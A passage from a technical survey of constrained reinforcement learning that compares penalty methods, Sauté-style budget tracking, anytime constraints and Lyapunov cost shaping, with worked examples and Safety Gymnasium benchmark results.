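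Zhang and Guo's method, SMPO, multiplies the reward at every step by a weight that depends on the run's expected total cost, which is the cost so far plus a learned prediction of the future cost. With their example settings and a budget of 25, the weight is 0.996 at an expected total of 20, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. The agent keeps nearly its full reward until the expected total comes close to the budget.

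This does not solve the constrained problem in the shortcut example. The predicted cost of the shortcut is 1 however rarely the agent takes it, so with the same base of 3 in Zhang and Guo's formula, the weight is about −7 and the agent always goes slow. In practice, Zhang and Guo cap the predicted future cost at the budget. The weight for the shortcut is then 0, and both actions earn nothing, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. A negative weight also turns negative rewards into positive ones, so an agent over its budget could gain by wasting energy. Zhang and Guo report a better overall balance of reward and safety than several earlier methods, but their design is closer to a budget on each run than to a budget on the average.

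### Exact penalties with neural networks

The exactness theorem applies to optimisation over all possible policies. A neural network can represent only some of them, and the visit frequencies of those it can represent need not form a convex set. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the network can represent only two policies, always going slow and always taking the shortcut. With κ = 1.1, which is above λ*, the shortcut is worth 1 − 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.12 and going slow is worth 0, so the penalised optimum exceeds the budget. With only these two policies, κ must exceed 1.25 for the penalised optimum to stay within the budget.

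The agent also has to estimate its expected cost from a limited number of runs. With p = 0.2, it takes the shortcut more than four times in 37% of 20-run batches and so appears to be over budget. A large κ amplifies these errors.

Most recent methods build on PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. C3PO, by Milosevic and colleagues, penalises any update that would use more than a fraction w of the remaining budget. They set w = 0.05, so if a policy has a cost of 15 and a budget of 25, an update that raises the cost by more than 0.5 is penalised. They argue that a policy that reaches the limit too early is more likely to get stuck at a poor solution. Once the policy is over budget, C3PO applies the ordinary exact penalty, which the earlier method P3O uses throughout. Gao and colleagues instead use a linear penalty for small violations, where a finite weight is enough,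 and a quadratic one for large violations.

Sun and colleagues' method, FCPO, combines an exact penalty with a limit on how far each update can change the policy. They prove that an idealised version never increases the violation and, once within budget, stays within it while improving the reward. The practical version takes larger steps and has a weaker guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.01 on the policy change (measured by KL divergence), their formula allows the cost to exceed the budget by about 1,400δ, where δ is the most that one step under the new policy can change the expected future cost from any state. Unless δ is tiny, this bound is too loose to be of much use for a budget of 25.

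*CSPO* keeps the Lagrange multiplier but adds a correction whenever the policy is over budget. The effective price is

λ + α (C(π) − d0) / (‖g‖² + ε),

where g is the gradient of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters, α sets the strength and ε is a small constant. A steep cost gets a smaller correction, so that the policy does not overshoot. In the shortcut example, with p itself as the parameter, the gradient is 1. If the agent starts at p = 1 with λ = 0, then α = 0.85 gives an immediate price of 0.68. The ordinary update with η = 0.1 needs nine rounds to get that far.

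The correction and its gradient are zero within the budget, so the correction does not change the problem's KKT points, which satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. When a neural network represents the policy, a KKT point is not necessarily the best policy, so the result does not guarantee the highest feasible reward.

### Benchmark results

All three methods have results on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a budget of 25. In the four tasks that the experiments share, they achieved these rewards, with the constraint cost in brackets:

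| Task | C3PO | FCPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 (15.0) | 3,336 (17.1) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 (13.3) | 3,053 (5.1) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Humanoid | 5,389 (1.2) | 6,620 (5.9) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (37.9) | 21.3 (29.8) | 23.8 (23.7) |

For comparison, Milosevic and colleagues' plain PPO agent earned a reward of 5,402 on Ant with a cost of 887, so every method here prevented most of the violations.

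The columns can't be compared fairly because the experiments differ in their implementations and in how they measure performance. For example, the reward for PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with the standard Lagrange multiplier update, was 9.4 on PointGoal in Milosevic and colleagues' tests and 21.8 in CSPO's. On HalfCheetah, it was 3,033 and 1,841, respectively. These differences are larger than many of the new methods' improvements over their baselines.

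In the C3PO paper's own comparison, C3PO had the highest reward among methods within budget on two of eight tasks, Hopper and PointPush. It exceeded the budget on two others, including CarButton, where its cost was 53.4. Milosevic and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms earlier PPO-style penalty methods, but P3O earned more on Ant while staying within budget. On Humanoid, C3PO used hardly any of its budget, while a PID method earned 5,877 at a cost of 20.3. An optimal policy would have used the rest of the budget, so C3PO's lower reward comes from learning and not from the constraint.

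FCPO stayed within budget on six of eight tasks, all but the two Goal tasks, and on those six it had the highest reward of any method within budget. Varying its penalty weight from 5 to 40 made little difference, as the theorem would predict for weights above the multiplier. But the results in Sun and colleagues' main table come from models trained with one fixed random seed, so they do not show how much performance varies between training runs. The table also lists identical results for two baselines on CarCircle, probably because of a copying error.

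These tests also ran the policy without its randomness, which can change whether it is safe. In the shortcut example, a policy that takes the shortcut with probability p = 0.2 would always take the slow route. With a budget of 0.6, the best policy has p = 0.6 and would always take the shortcut, which exceeds the budget. On PointCircle, FCPO's reward was 96 in the tests and about 47 during training.

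CSPO stayed within budget on all nine of its tasks, and on the four navigation tasks it earned more reward than every baseline that stayed within budget. Some margins were small. On PointGoal, CSPO earned 23.8 and an augmented Lagrangian method earned 23.1, with overlapping confidence intervals. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS stayed within budget and earned 2,871, compared with 2,008 for CSPO. The CSPO experiments used α = 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, so the designer may have to tune α for each kind of task.

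### A guarantee for the final policy

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, prove that gradient-based learning with a penalty can find a nearly optimal policy. Their agent maximises the entropy of its visit frequencies, which means it spreads its visits as evenly as a constraint, such as a budget, allows. A total reward meets the smoothness condition in their proof because it is linear in the visit frequencies, but they state the theorem for entropy.

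The penalty is β times the squared violation. At each update, Wolf and colleagues' algorithm estimates the current visit frequencies, uses them to compute a temporary reward for each state and action, and takes an ordinary policy gradient step on that reward. The penalised problem is convex in the visit frequencies, so any local optimum in those frequencies is also a global one. To extend this result to the policy's parameters, they assume that the map from parameters to frequencies is locally invertible and that small changes in frequency need only small changes in the parameters. They verify these assumptions for finite problems with a separate parameter for each state and action, but a neural network may not satisfy them.

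Under these assumptions and strong duality, the final policy has an expected objective within ε of the best feasible value and an expected violation of at most ε. For a linear constraint such as a budget, strong duality requires only that some feasible policy exists. Earlier results for this problem covered only averages over training, in which slack in some rounds can offset violations in others. For the new guarantee, the number of runs grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by about 64. The policy may remain slightly over budget, since a squared penalty is not exact.

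In a grid world, Wolf and colleagues compared their penalty method with a primal-dual method over the last 1,000 epochs of ten training runs. The violation was at most 0.01 in 92% of the saved policies with the penalty method and in 51% with the primal-dual method. Increasing β from 1 to 100 barely changed the final entropy but raised the training time from about 5,000 epochs to 10,000. They also tested both methods on a cart that had to swing up a pole while staying within its track limits. The theorem does not apply there because the states are continuous, but the results were similar, at 94% and 53%.

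## Adding the remaining safety budget to the state

A fixed penalty can enforce a safety budget on every run if the agent can observe how much of the budget is left, though it cannot make the agent use exactly the average risk that a budget allows. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and penalises the agent once that budget falls below zero. "Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".

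An agent that knows its remaining budget can earn more while staying within it. Suppose a run offers the shortcut twice. Each shortcut earns 1 and leads to hazard half the time, at a constraint cost of 1, and the total constraint cost of any run may not exceed 1. An agent that does not remember whether the first shortcut led to hazard can safely take only one, so it earns 1. An agent that tracks its budget takes the first shortcut, and takes the second only if the first did not lead to hazard. It earns 1.5 on average and never exceeds the budget.

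### Updating the remaining budget

Let γ be the discount factor of the constraint. After t steps, the agent has spent the discounted sum of the constraint costs so far. Sauté subtracts this sum from the budget d0 and divides the result by γᵗ:

zₜ = ( d0 − Σ γᵏ d(sₖ) ) / γᵗ, where k runs from 0 to t − 1.

One more step subtracts γᵗd(sₜ) from the numerator and adds another factor of γ to the denominator, so

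zₜ₊₁ = ( zₜ − d(sₜ) ) / γ, with z₀ = d0.

The division expresses the budget in terms of costs at the current step. With γ = 0.9, a cost at step 10 is discounted to 35% of its size, so an unused budget of 1 can cover a cost of 2.87 at that step.

The total constraint cost depends on the whole history of the run, which an ordinary policy does not take as input. But the next value of the remaining budget z depends only on the current z and the current cost, so the pair (s, z) is Markovian. Adding z to the state therefore gives an ordinary MDP with a larger set of states.

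This construction requires non-negative constraint costs. The running total then never falls, so a run ends within budget exactly when z stays at or above zero at every step.

Discounting causes problems in long runs because an unspent budget keeps growing, by about 23,000-fold over 1,000 steps when γ = 0.99. Sootla and colleagues set γ = 1 for the constraint in all their experiments. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) tested discounted and undiscounted versions of a similar method in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* and found that the discounted one performed substantially worse. They suggest that the wide range of tracked values makes early training too hard.

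### Replacing the task cost

Sootla and colleagues minimise a non-negative task cost c instead of maximising a reward. They replace it with

c̃ₙ(s, z, a) = c(s, a) if z ≥ 0, and n if z < 0,

where n is a large number. In the ideal version n is infinite. If transitions are deterministic, the ideal version has the same optimal policies as the constrained problem and its Lagrangian form. Any run over budget has an infinite cost, and every other run keeps its original cost.

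With random transitions, even a tiny probability of exceeding the budget makes a policy's expected cost infinite. An optimal policy with a finite expected cost therefore stays within budget with probability 1 and has the lowest task cost of all policies that do.

Infinite costs are hard for a learning algorithm to handle, and they break the usual contraction argument because the difference between two infinite values is undefined. With a finite n, all costs are bounded, so the discounted Bellman operator on the pairs (s, z) is a contraction again. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values then satisfy a Bellman equation and that some optimal policy depends only on s and z. They also prove that, as n grows, the optimal values increase monotonically to those of the ideal problem.

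The values cannot fall, because raising n never lowers any cost. Proving that they reach the right limit is harder in continuous problems, and the proof assumes that

- the set of actions is compact (closed and bounded, for ordinary numerical actions);
- the reshaped cost is lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never above the limit of nearby values;
- the probabilities of the next state and budget vary continuously with the current state, budget and action.

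The first two assumptions help ensure that a best action exists, and the third preserves this property when the Bellman operator averages over next states. The jump in c̃ₙ at z = 0 is allowed as long as n is at least as large as every task cost, because a remaining budget of exactly zero still counts as safe.

The last assumption also requires the constraint cost to be continuous, because the next budget depends directly on it. In the paper's pendulum tasks, the cost falls smoothly to zero at the edge of the unsafe region, but in its Safety Gym tasks the robot incurs a cost for every step inside an unsafe area, so the cost jumps at the edge and the theorem does not apply as stated. Finite problems meet all three assumptions automatically.

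### What a finite n leaves open

The convergence theorem concerns values and does not guarantee that the optimal policy is safe at any finite n. Suppose an agent chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, receives a reward of x, and crashes with probability x². A crash exceeds the budget and incurs a penalty of n. The expected total is x − nx², which is highest at x = 1/(2n), where the agent still crashes with probability 1/(4n²).

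| n | Best speed | Expected total | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025% |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals converge to the right limit, but at every finite n the agent accepts some risk of crashing. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that they can solve the ideal problem only approximately, and that in some settings a large n may not give a good approximation to the safe policy. They also note that the Bellman equation may fail in the limit without further assumptions.

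In a finite problem where some policy is perfectly safe, a large enough n works for the same reason a fixed failure penalty does, but the designer still has to know how large n must be.

### The price of safety on every run

In the shortcut example, z starts at 0.2. The slow route leaves it there, while a visit to hazard lowers it to −0.8. If a run that ends over budget incurs a single penalty of n, the shortcut returns 1 − n. For any n above 1, the agent never takes the shortcut, so it earns 0. The best policy that only has to meet the budget on average earns 0.2, so requiring safety on every run lowers the return by 0.2.

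For any budget d0 below 1, the agent can earn a reward of d0 if the budget applies to the average over runs, but nothing if it applies to every run. This difference grows with the budget, reaching 0.99 at a budget of 0.99. At a budget of 1 it drops to zero, because a visit to hazard no longer exceeds the budget.

The example also shows a problem with implementing the formula for c̃ₙ directly. The formula uses the budget at the start of a step, so the penalty for a violation comes one step late, or never if the run ends first. The software should therefore subtract the step's constraint cost from the budget before deciding whether to apply the penalty.

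### Sauté's experiments

Sauté changes only the environment, so designers can combine it with almost any learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues applied it to three model-free algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC) and two model-based ones. They trained each combination five times and usually tested each policy on 100 runs. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, every run of the three model-free versions stayed within budget. The Lagrangian versions and CPO, which both constrain average cost, each had runs that exceeded it. However, 500 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation probability of up to about 0.6%, so a test of this size cannot confirm safety with probability 1.

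On a double pendulum with a safety budget of 40, the Lagrangian agent and CPO met the limit on average, but the average hid that they favoured safety from some starting positions and reward from others. Sauté kept its runs within budget and had the best overall performance. Removing the remaining budget from the state but keeping the penalty made the agent too cautious, and it earned much less reward. The same change did little harm on the single pendulum, because every run started near the same position and used up the budget at a similar rate.

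The choice of n mattered little. On the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100,000. The 95th percentile of the constraint cost stayed between 39.4 and 39.7, and the average reward ranged from 72 to 84, with the highest at n = 1,000. Even n = 0 deterred the agent from exceeding the budget, since the agent earned no more reward after doing so. The largest values produced more outliers, which they attribute to numerical problems.

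In Safety Gym, a simulated robot had to reach a goal near an unsafe area, with a budget of 20. These figures come from the training runs:

| Robot and method | Reward | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Sauté | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Point, Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.21 | 52 | 55 |
| Car, Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Car, Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |

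Sauté reduced reward only slightly and avoided nearly all violations. For the car, at least 99% of runs had no cost, but the average over all runs was 0.22. The remaining runs must therefore have averaged about 22 or more, so some of them exceeded the budget. The Lagrangian agents had little incentive to improve because the researchers had set the budget to roughly the average cost of an unconstrained agent.

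Since the budget is the starting value of z, one policy can work for several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80. These policies performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, though a few runs exceeded the budget. Drawing a random budget between 5 and 100 at the start of each training run reduced these violations.

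Sauté does not prevent violations during training, and each additional constraint adds another variable to the state. The paper did not test multiple constraints.

### Later tests and extensions

Independent results are mixed. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) found that Sauté satisfied the constraints best in Safety Gym tasks with a budget above 1, but failed to do so in a robotic-hand task and a driving task. The paper suggests that the cause may be how Sauté encodes the remaining budget. The encoding probably fails because, when a single accident exhausts the budget, z stays constant until the accident, which is too late to be useful, as in the shortcut example. In *SteinGate* (2026), Sauté with PPO had smaller violations than the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gymnasium but still frequently exceeded the limit.

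A simulator that differs from reality can also undermine the guarantee. *SPiDR* (2025) used Sauté to train a controller to balance a pole on a cart, varying the simulator's settings at random. The controller violated its constraints until the researchers added SPiDR's correction for modelling errors.

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to text generation. The state is the prompt and the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and a separate model assigns a cost to harmful text. They prove a counterpart of Sauté's guarantee. Their program, InferenceGuard, samples several continuations and keeps those that score best on usefulness and predicted safety.

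With a budget of 10, 91.04% of responses from Alpaca-7B stayed within the limit, as did all responses from Beaver-7B, a model with prior safety training. The theorem covers an optimal policy, whereas a search through a limited number of continuations may never find a safe one, so the failures do not contradict the theorem. The guarantee also depends on the model that assigns the costs, since harmful text that it fails to detect uses up none of the budget.

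Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested how much the extra state variable contributes by itself. Their method, UCP, tracks the accumulated cost and uses a Lagrange multiplier to penalise only the part of an episode's cost above the budget. They compared several variants on CarGoal1, a navigation task in Safety Gymnasium, with a budget of 25, five training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run.

| Tracks past cost | Constraint applies to | Training budget | Reward | Average cost | Runs over budget |
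|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Average cost | 25 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Yes | Average cost | 25 | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Yes | Excess cost | 25 | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Yes | Excess cost | Random, 0 to 30 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

Tracking the cost made almost no difference while the constraint still applied to the average. Penalising the excess greatly reduced the number of runs over budget but lowered the reward somewhat. The last row shows the full method, which handles the whole range of budgets with one policy. It earned more reward than all the baselines, including Sauté, on all 16 navigation tasks, although part of this advantage may come from better value estimation.

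### Anytime constraints

A designer can also enforce the budget by removing unsafe actions, which makes n unnecessary. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) studies constraints under which the accumulated cost must never exceed the budget, with probability 1. Costs can be negative, as when a car refuels at a filling station, but the car must never run out of fuel on the way.

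The method adds the accumulated cost to the state. It then builds the set of reachable states forward from the start and allows an action only if none of its possible immediate costs would push the total over the budget. The result is an unconstrained MDP that any standard algorithm can solve. A state with no allowed actions has a value of minus infinity, so the agent avoids it. In the shortcut example, every action in hazard costs 1, so no action is allowed there and the agent chooses slow.

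The optimal policy never needs to randomise. If a random policy always stays within budget, so does every choice it might make, and the agent can pick the best one. This is an advantage over budgets on average cost, which can require randomising.

The difficulty is that planning time grows in proportion to the number of possible accumulated costs. If each step costs 0 or 1, a run of H steps has at most H + 1 possible totals. If the costs are arbitrary decimals, each step can double the number of totals, giving up to 32,768 after 15 steps. McMahan and Zhu needed about a minute to solve a 15-step problem exactly.

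No algorithm can avoid this growth in every case unless P = NP, because the problem includes the knapsack problem as a special case. At each step the agent can take an item or skip it. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the knapsack's capacity is the budget. With two or more constraints, even finding a policy that satisfies them is NP-hard. The method is still efficient if there are few constraints and the costs need only a few digits.

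For other cases, McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, which keeps the number of possible cost totals manageable if no single cost is too large. Rounding lowers the cost counted at each step by less than ε/H. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best safe policy and exceeds the budget by at most ε.

A designer who cannot accept any excess can run the same algorithm with a budget of d0 − ε, but this may lose a lot of reward. In the shortcut example, lowering the budget from 1 to 0.9 reduces the best reward from 1 to 0.

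Their timing experiments are less demanding than they seem because no policy could exceed the budget. The problems had at most 100 steps, each cost was a random number between 0 and 1, and the budget was 100. The approximate method solved these problems in about 2 seconds when it allowed a 10% excess, and in at most 0.0008 seconds when it allowed a 100% excess. In the faster test, the rounding unit was at least 1, so every cost became zero and the method had only one total to track.

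### Penalising only the runs that exceed the budget

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, use the accumulated cost to calculate a penalty in proportion to the violation. If a run has reward R and total constraint cost D, the agent receives

R if D ≤ d0, and R − λD if D > d0.

The penalty is λ times the whole accumulated cost at the step where that cost first exceeds the budget, and λ times each new cost after that. Unlike an ordinary Lagrangian penalty, it does not apply to runs that stay within budget.

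Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ also keeps the average cost within budget. Let Ψ* be the highest expected reward without any constraint and Ψ the highest if every run must stay within budget. Let φ* be the budget minus the largest contribution that runs within budget can make to the expected cost. Then any λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ)/φ* is large enough. In the shortcut example, this bound is 1/0.2 = 5, though the agent stops taking the shortcut once λ exceeds 1. The resulting policy is feasible but earns 0. The theorem does not guarantee the best reward achievable under an average budget.

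The method also covers tail risk if it uses a different penalty, λ times the excess D − d0. Jiang and colleagues state that for every λ there is a limit β such that any optimal policy for the penalised problem is also optimal for the problem that caps the expected excess at β. They relate this to conditional value at risk, the average cost in the worst few per cent of runs.

However, a designer who starts from β may not find a matching λ. In the shortcut example, taking the shortcut with probability 0.2 has an expected excess of 0.16, but no λ makes this the only optimal policy. Because the penalty applies to each run's excess, the two routes tie at λ = 1.25, and one route is better at any other λ. The theorem as stated fails at this tie, since no single β makes all the tied policies optimal.

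The example in Jiang and colleagues' paper overstates their method's advantage over Sauté. An agent with a budget of 4 can take either of two risky routes, each with reward 8 and cost 5, or a safe route with reward 3 and cost 3. The paper reports a reward of 4 for their method and 3 for Sauté, but they required only their own agent to choose each route at least 10% of the time. Without this requirement, their agent would also always take the safe route and earn 3. When the budget limits average cost, the best policy takes a risky route half the time and earns an average reward of 5.5.

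The practical algorithm, Safe SAC, also filters out actions that it predicts will exceed the budget. On two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 15, it had the highest reward among the methods within budget, averaged over five training runs. The penalty still mattered in a grid-world test, where values of λ from 1 to 10 worked well but 0.001 was little better than no penalty.

### Tracking a budget for the average

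The exact remaining budget is the wrong quantity to track if the constraint applies to the average cost. Suppose the shortcut leads to hazard only 10% of the time. Always taking it has an expected cost of 0.1, which is within an average budget of 0.2. But reaching hazard incurs a cost of 1, so an agent that must never exceed its remaining budget of 0.2 would have to avoid the shortcut.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, solve this by changing the update. Let V(s) be the lowest expected future cost from state s, and Q(s, a) the lowest after taking action a there. With a current budget of b, the agent may choose only actions with Q(s, a) ≤ b, and its next budget is

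b′ = V(s′) + ( b − Q(s, a) ) / γ.

The agent's new budget is therefore always the unavoidable cost of its next state plus its spare budget. In this version of the shortcut, the spare budget is 0.1, so the new budget is 1.1 in the hazard and 0.1 otherwise. The average is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is the original budget. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy that follows these rules keeps its expected cost within budget.

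The rules can exclude good policies. In the original shortcut example, where the shortcut always leads to a hazard, Q is 1, so the agent is never allowed to take it, although p = 0.2 would be feasible. In grid-world tests with random movements, the method stayed within budget but earned slightly less than the optimal policy. The method also requires accurate estimates of V and Q, which the agent has to learn from recorded data.

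Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, use a tracked total for tasks that never end, where the constraint limits the long-run average cost per step. Their extra state variable z is the accumulated excess over this limit, and it falls whenever a step's cost is below the limit. When z changes to z′, they add Φ(z) − Φ(z′) to the reward, where Φ is zero for negative z, grows quadratically up to a threshold W and then grows linearly with slope Λ. With W = 10 and Λ = 4, raising the excess from 0 to 1 lowers the reward by 0.2, while raising it from 10 to 11 lowers the reward by 4.

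These differences telescope, as in potential-based shaping, but the last potential remains in the sum. After T steps, the agent's total is its reward minus Φ of the final excess, so the shaping can change which policy is best. The slope of Φ acts like a state-dependent Lagrange multiplier that needs no separate updates. Unlike Sauté's penalty, this slope stays moderate however large the excess becomes.

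For finite problems, Yu and colleagues prove that the lost reward and the total excess both grow roughly as √T with high probability, so running four times as long roughly halves the average excess per step. The designer must know in advance how far below the limit some policy can stay, but does not need to know the policy itself.

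## Shaping the constraint cost around a safe baseline policy

If the designer divides the budget among the states beforehand, the agent does not have to track it during a run. Chow and colleagues do this using a safe baseline policy, a feasible policy that the designer already has. Their method leaves the reward unchanged and turns the single limit on the total constraint cost into a condition on the action probabilities in each state. Any policy that meets all the conditions stays within the budget on average.

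The baseline can be poor at the task. One choice is the policy with the lowest expected constraint cost. In the shortcut example, this policy always goes slow. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, suggest a simple hand-designed controller. In their experiments, they trained the baseline to minimise the constraint cost, but they warn that such training can cause violations in the real world.

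Chow and colleagues minimise a task cost, which is the same as maximising a reward of the opposite sign. There is again no discounting, and H is their upper bound on the number of steps in an episode.

### Lyapunov functions and the policies they allow

In control theory, a Lyapunov function is typically something like the energy of a pendulum with friction. The energy keeps falling until the pendulum comes to rest, and checking that it falls at each moment is easier than predicting the whole motion. According to Chow and colleagues, earlier uses in reinforcement learning relied on hand-designed functions. They construct theirs from the baseline policy, and it measures an allowance for future constraint cost rather than energy.

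Let D^π(s) be the expected constraint cost of following policy π from state s to the end of the episode. Let E_π[L(s′)] be the average of a function L over the next states when the agent acts according to π in s, and write E_B for the baseline π_B. A Lyapunov function L is never negative, is zero when the episode has ended, and satisfies

d(s) + E_B[ L(s′) ] ≤ L(s) in every state, and L(s₀) ≤ d0.

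The function L allows another policy π if the same one-step inequality holds for π:

d(s) + E_π[ L(s′) ] ≤ L(s) in every state.

The inequality means that the allowance in a state must be at least the cost of that state plus the average allowance of the next one. The baseline meets this condition by definition, so at least one policy is always allowed. A Lyapunov function also always exists, because the baseline's own expected cost D^B satisfies the inequality with equality.

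Every allowed policy is feasible. To prove it, start with the inequality at s₀ and apply it again to each L that appears on the right:

L(s₀) ≥ d(s₀) + E[ L(s₁) ] ≥ d(s₀) + E[ d(s₁) + L(s₂) ] ≥ … ≥ D^π(s₀).

The episode ends after at most H steps, and L is then zero, so only the constraint costs remain. The policy's expected cost is therefore at most L(s₀), which is at most d0. This argument applies the one-step check for upper bounds on a value function to the constraint cost.

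The same argument works from any other state, so D^π(s) ≤ L(s) everywhere. L(s) therefore acts as a budget from s onward.

When L is approximate, the inequality may fail by up to ξ in each state. The proof also shows that these errors add up over the run, so the policy's cost can exceed L(s₀) by as much as Hξ. With 200-step episodes and an error of 0.01, the excess can reach 2. Kushwaha and Biron list as an open problem whether Lyapunov functions remain valid under approximation errors and in conditions that differ from training.

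Chow and colleagues also extend the method to a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. They add a flag to the state that records whether the agent has already been in an unsafe state, and count a cost of 1 only on the first visit. The expected total cost then equals the probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

### The inequality as a limit on the shaped cost

Subtracting L(s) from both sides of the inequality gives

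E_π[ d(s) + L(s′) − L(s) ] ≤ 0.

The expression in brackets is the constraint cost after potential-based shaping with L as the potential. A policy is allowed if its expected shaped cost is at most zero in every state.

Shaping alone excludes no policy, as long as the budget also falls by L(s₀). The restriction comes from limiting the expected shaped cost in each state instead of limiting the total. This rules out feasible policies that have a positive expected shaped cost in one state and make up for it in another.

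The choice of L therefore determines where the agent can use its cost budget. Suppose a run offers two shortcuts in a row, each through a hazard that costs 1, and the budget is 0.2. Let L be 0.2 before the first shortcut, 0.1 before the second, and, at each hazard, 1 plus the value of L at the next state. The agent may then take each shortcut with probability up to 0.1. This L rules out taking the first shortcut with probability 0.2 and never taking the second, even though that policy's expected cost of 0.2 is within the budget. Changing L to 0 before the second shortcut allows that policy but rules out taking each shortcut with probability 0.1.

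Every feasible policy satisfies the inequality with its own expected cost D^π as the function, which makes the expected shaped cost zero in every state. The difficulty is finding a function that works for the optimal policy before knowing that policy.

The baseline's own cost D^B is usually too strict. It allows a policy only if, from every state, the average D^B of the next state is no higher than under the baseline. If the baseline always goes slow in the shortcut example, D^B is 0 at start and 1 at hazard, so the agent can never take the shortcut and the slack of 0.2 goes unused.

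Chow and colleagues discuss two older one-step conditions that could replace the budget. Both are stricter than necessary in this example. One limits the expected constraint cost of the next state to d0/H, which is 0.1 here, so the agent may take the shortcut only one time in ten. The other, from 1998, raises any action's future cost that is below d0 up to d0, then averages over the actions. Going slow then counts as 0.2 and the shortcut as at least 1, so the average exceeds the budget unless the agent always goes slow.

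### The cost-shaping lemma

To make use of the slack, Chow and colleagues add an extra cost ε(s) to the constraint cost and compute the baseline's expected total again:

L_ε(s) = E_B[ d(s₀) + ε(s₀) + d(s₁) + ε(s₁) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Their cost-shaping lemma states that some choice of ε makes L_ε equal to the expected constraint cost of the optimal policy. Write π* for the optimal policy, D* for its expected constraint cost and E_* for averages under it. The proof takes one line:

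D*(s) = d(s) + E_*[ D*(s′) ] = d(s) + ε(s) + E_B[ D*(s′) ], with ε(s) = E_*[ D*(s′) ] − E_B[ D*(s′) ].

The last expression for D*(s) is the baseline's Bellman operator with cost d + ε, applied to D*. D* is therefore a fixed point of this operator. The operator's only fixed point is L_ε, so D* = L_ε.

The extra cost ε(s) is the change in the expected constraint value of the next state when the optimal policy replaces the baseline in state s. Over a run of the baseline, the extra costs have an expected sum of D*(s₀) − D^B(s₀). If the constraint is binding at the optimum, this sum equals the baseline's entire slack. Unlike a potential, ε has to change the total constraint cost, because the optimal policy usually has a higher expected constraint cost than the baseline.

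The appendix proof in Chow and colleagues' paper reverses the sign of ε by subtracting the optimal policy's action probabilities from the baseline's. For a baseline that takes the shortcut with probability 0.1, ε at start would be −0.1 instead of 0.1, and L_ε would be 0 there instead of 0.2. The mistake does not affect the later theorems, which use only a bound on the size of ε that is the same for both signs.

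The lemma also describes L_ε as a Lyapunov function for the baseline, which is true only if ε is never negative. In the example with two shortcuts, suppose the baseline takes only the second, with probability 0.1, and the optimal policy takes only the first. Then ε is −0.1 before the second shortcut, and L_ε does not allow the baseline there. Every allowed policy is still safe, because the proof of its feasibility uses only the inequality for that policy.

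Sikchi and colleagues derive a useful form of the condition by substituting L_ε into the inequality. The constraint cost d(s) cancels, and a policy is allowed if

E_π[ L_ε(s′) ] − E_B[ L_ε(s′) ] ≤ ε(s) in every state.

The function ε(s) limits how much a policy may raise the expected next value of L by departing from the baseline in state s. Finding an ε that allows the optimal policy generally requires knowing that policy, as Sikchi and colleagues point out, and a designer who already knew it would not need the lemma.

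### A bound in place of the exact extra cost

Chow and colleagues therefore replace ε with an upper bound. Let D_max be the highest constraint cost of a single step, and TV(s) the total variation distance between the optimal policy and the baseline in state s. D* is never more than H·D_max, and the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities add up to 2·TV(s). The size of ε(s) is therefore at most

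ε*(s) = 2 · H · D_max · TV(s).

To compute ε*, the designer needs to know how far the optimal policy is from the baseline in each state, but not which actions the optimal policy takes or their costs.

The factor of 2 is not needed to bound ε. Action probabilities add up to 1, so the optimal policy takes from some actions the probability it adds to others, and the amount it moves is TV(s). Moving that much probability from next states with a future cost of 0 to ones with a future cost of H·D_max raises the average future cost by H·D_max·TV(s), which is half of ε*(s).

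Because ε* is never negative, L_ε* always allows the baseline. It is also at least as high as both D^B and D* in every state. But these properties don't guarantee that L_ε* is within the budget at s₀ or that it allows the optimal policy.

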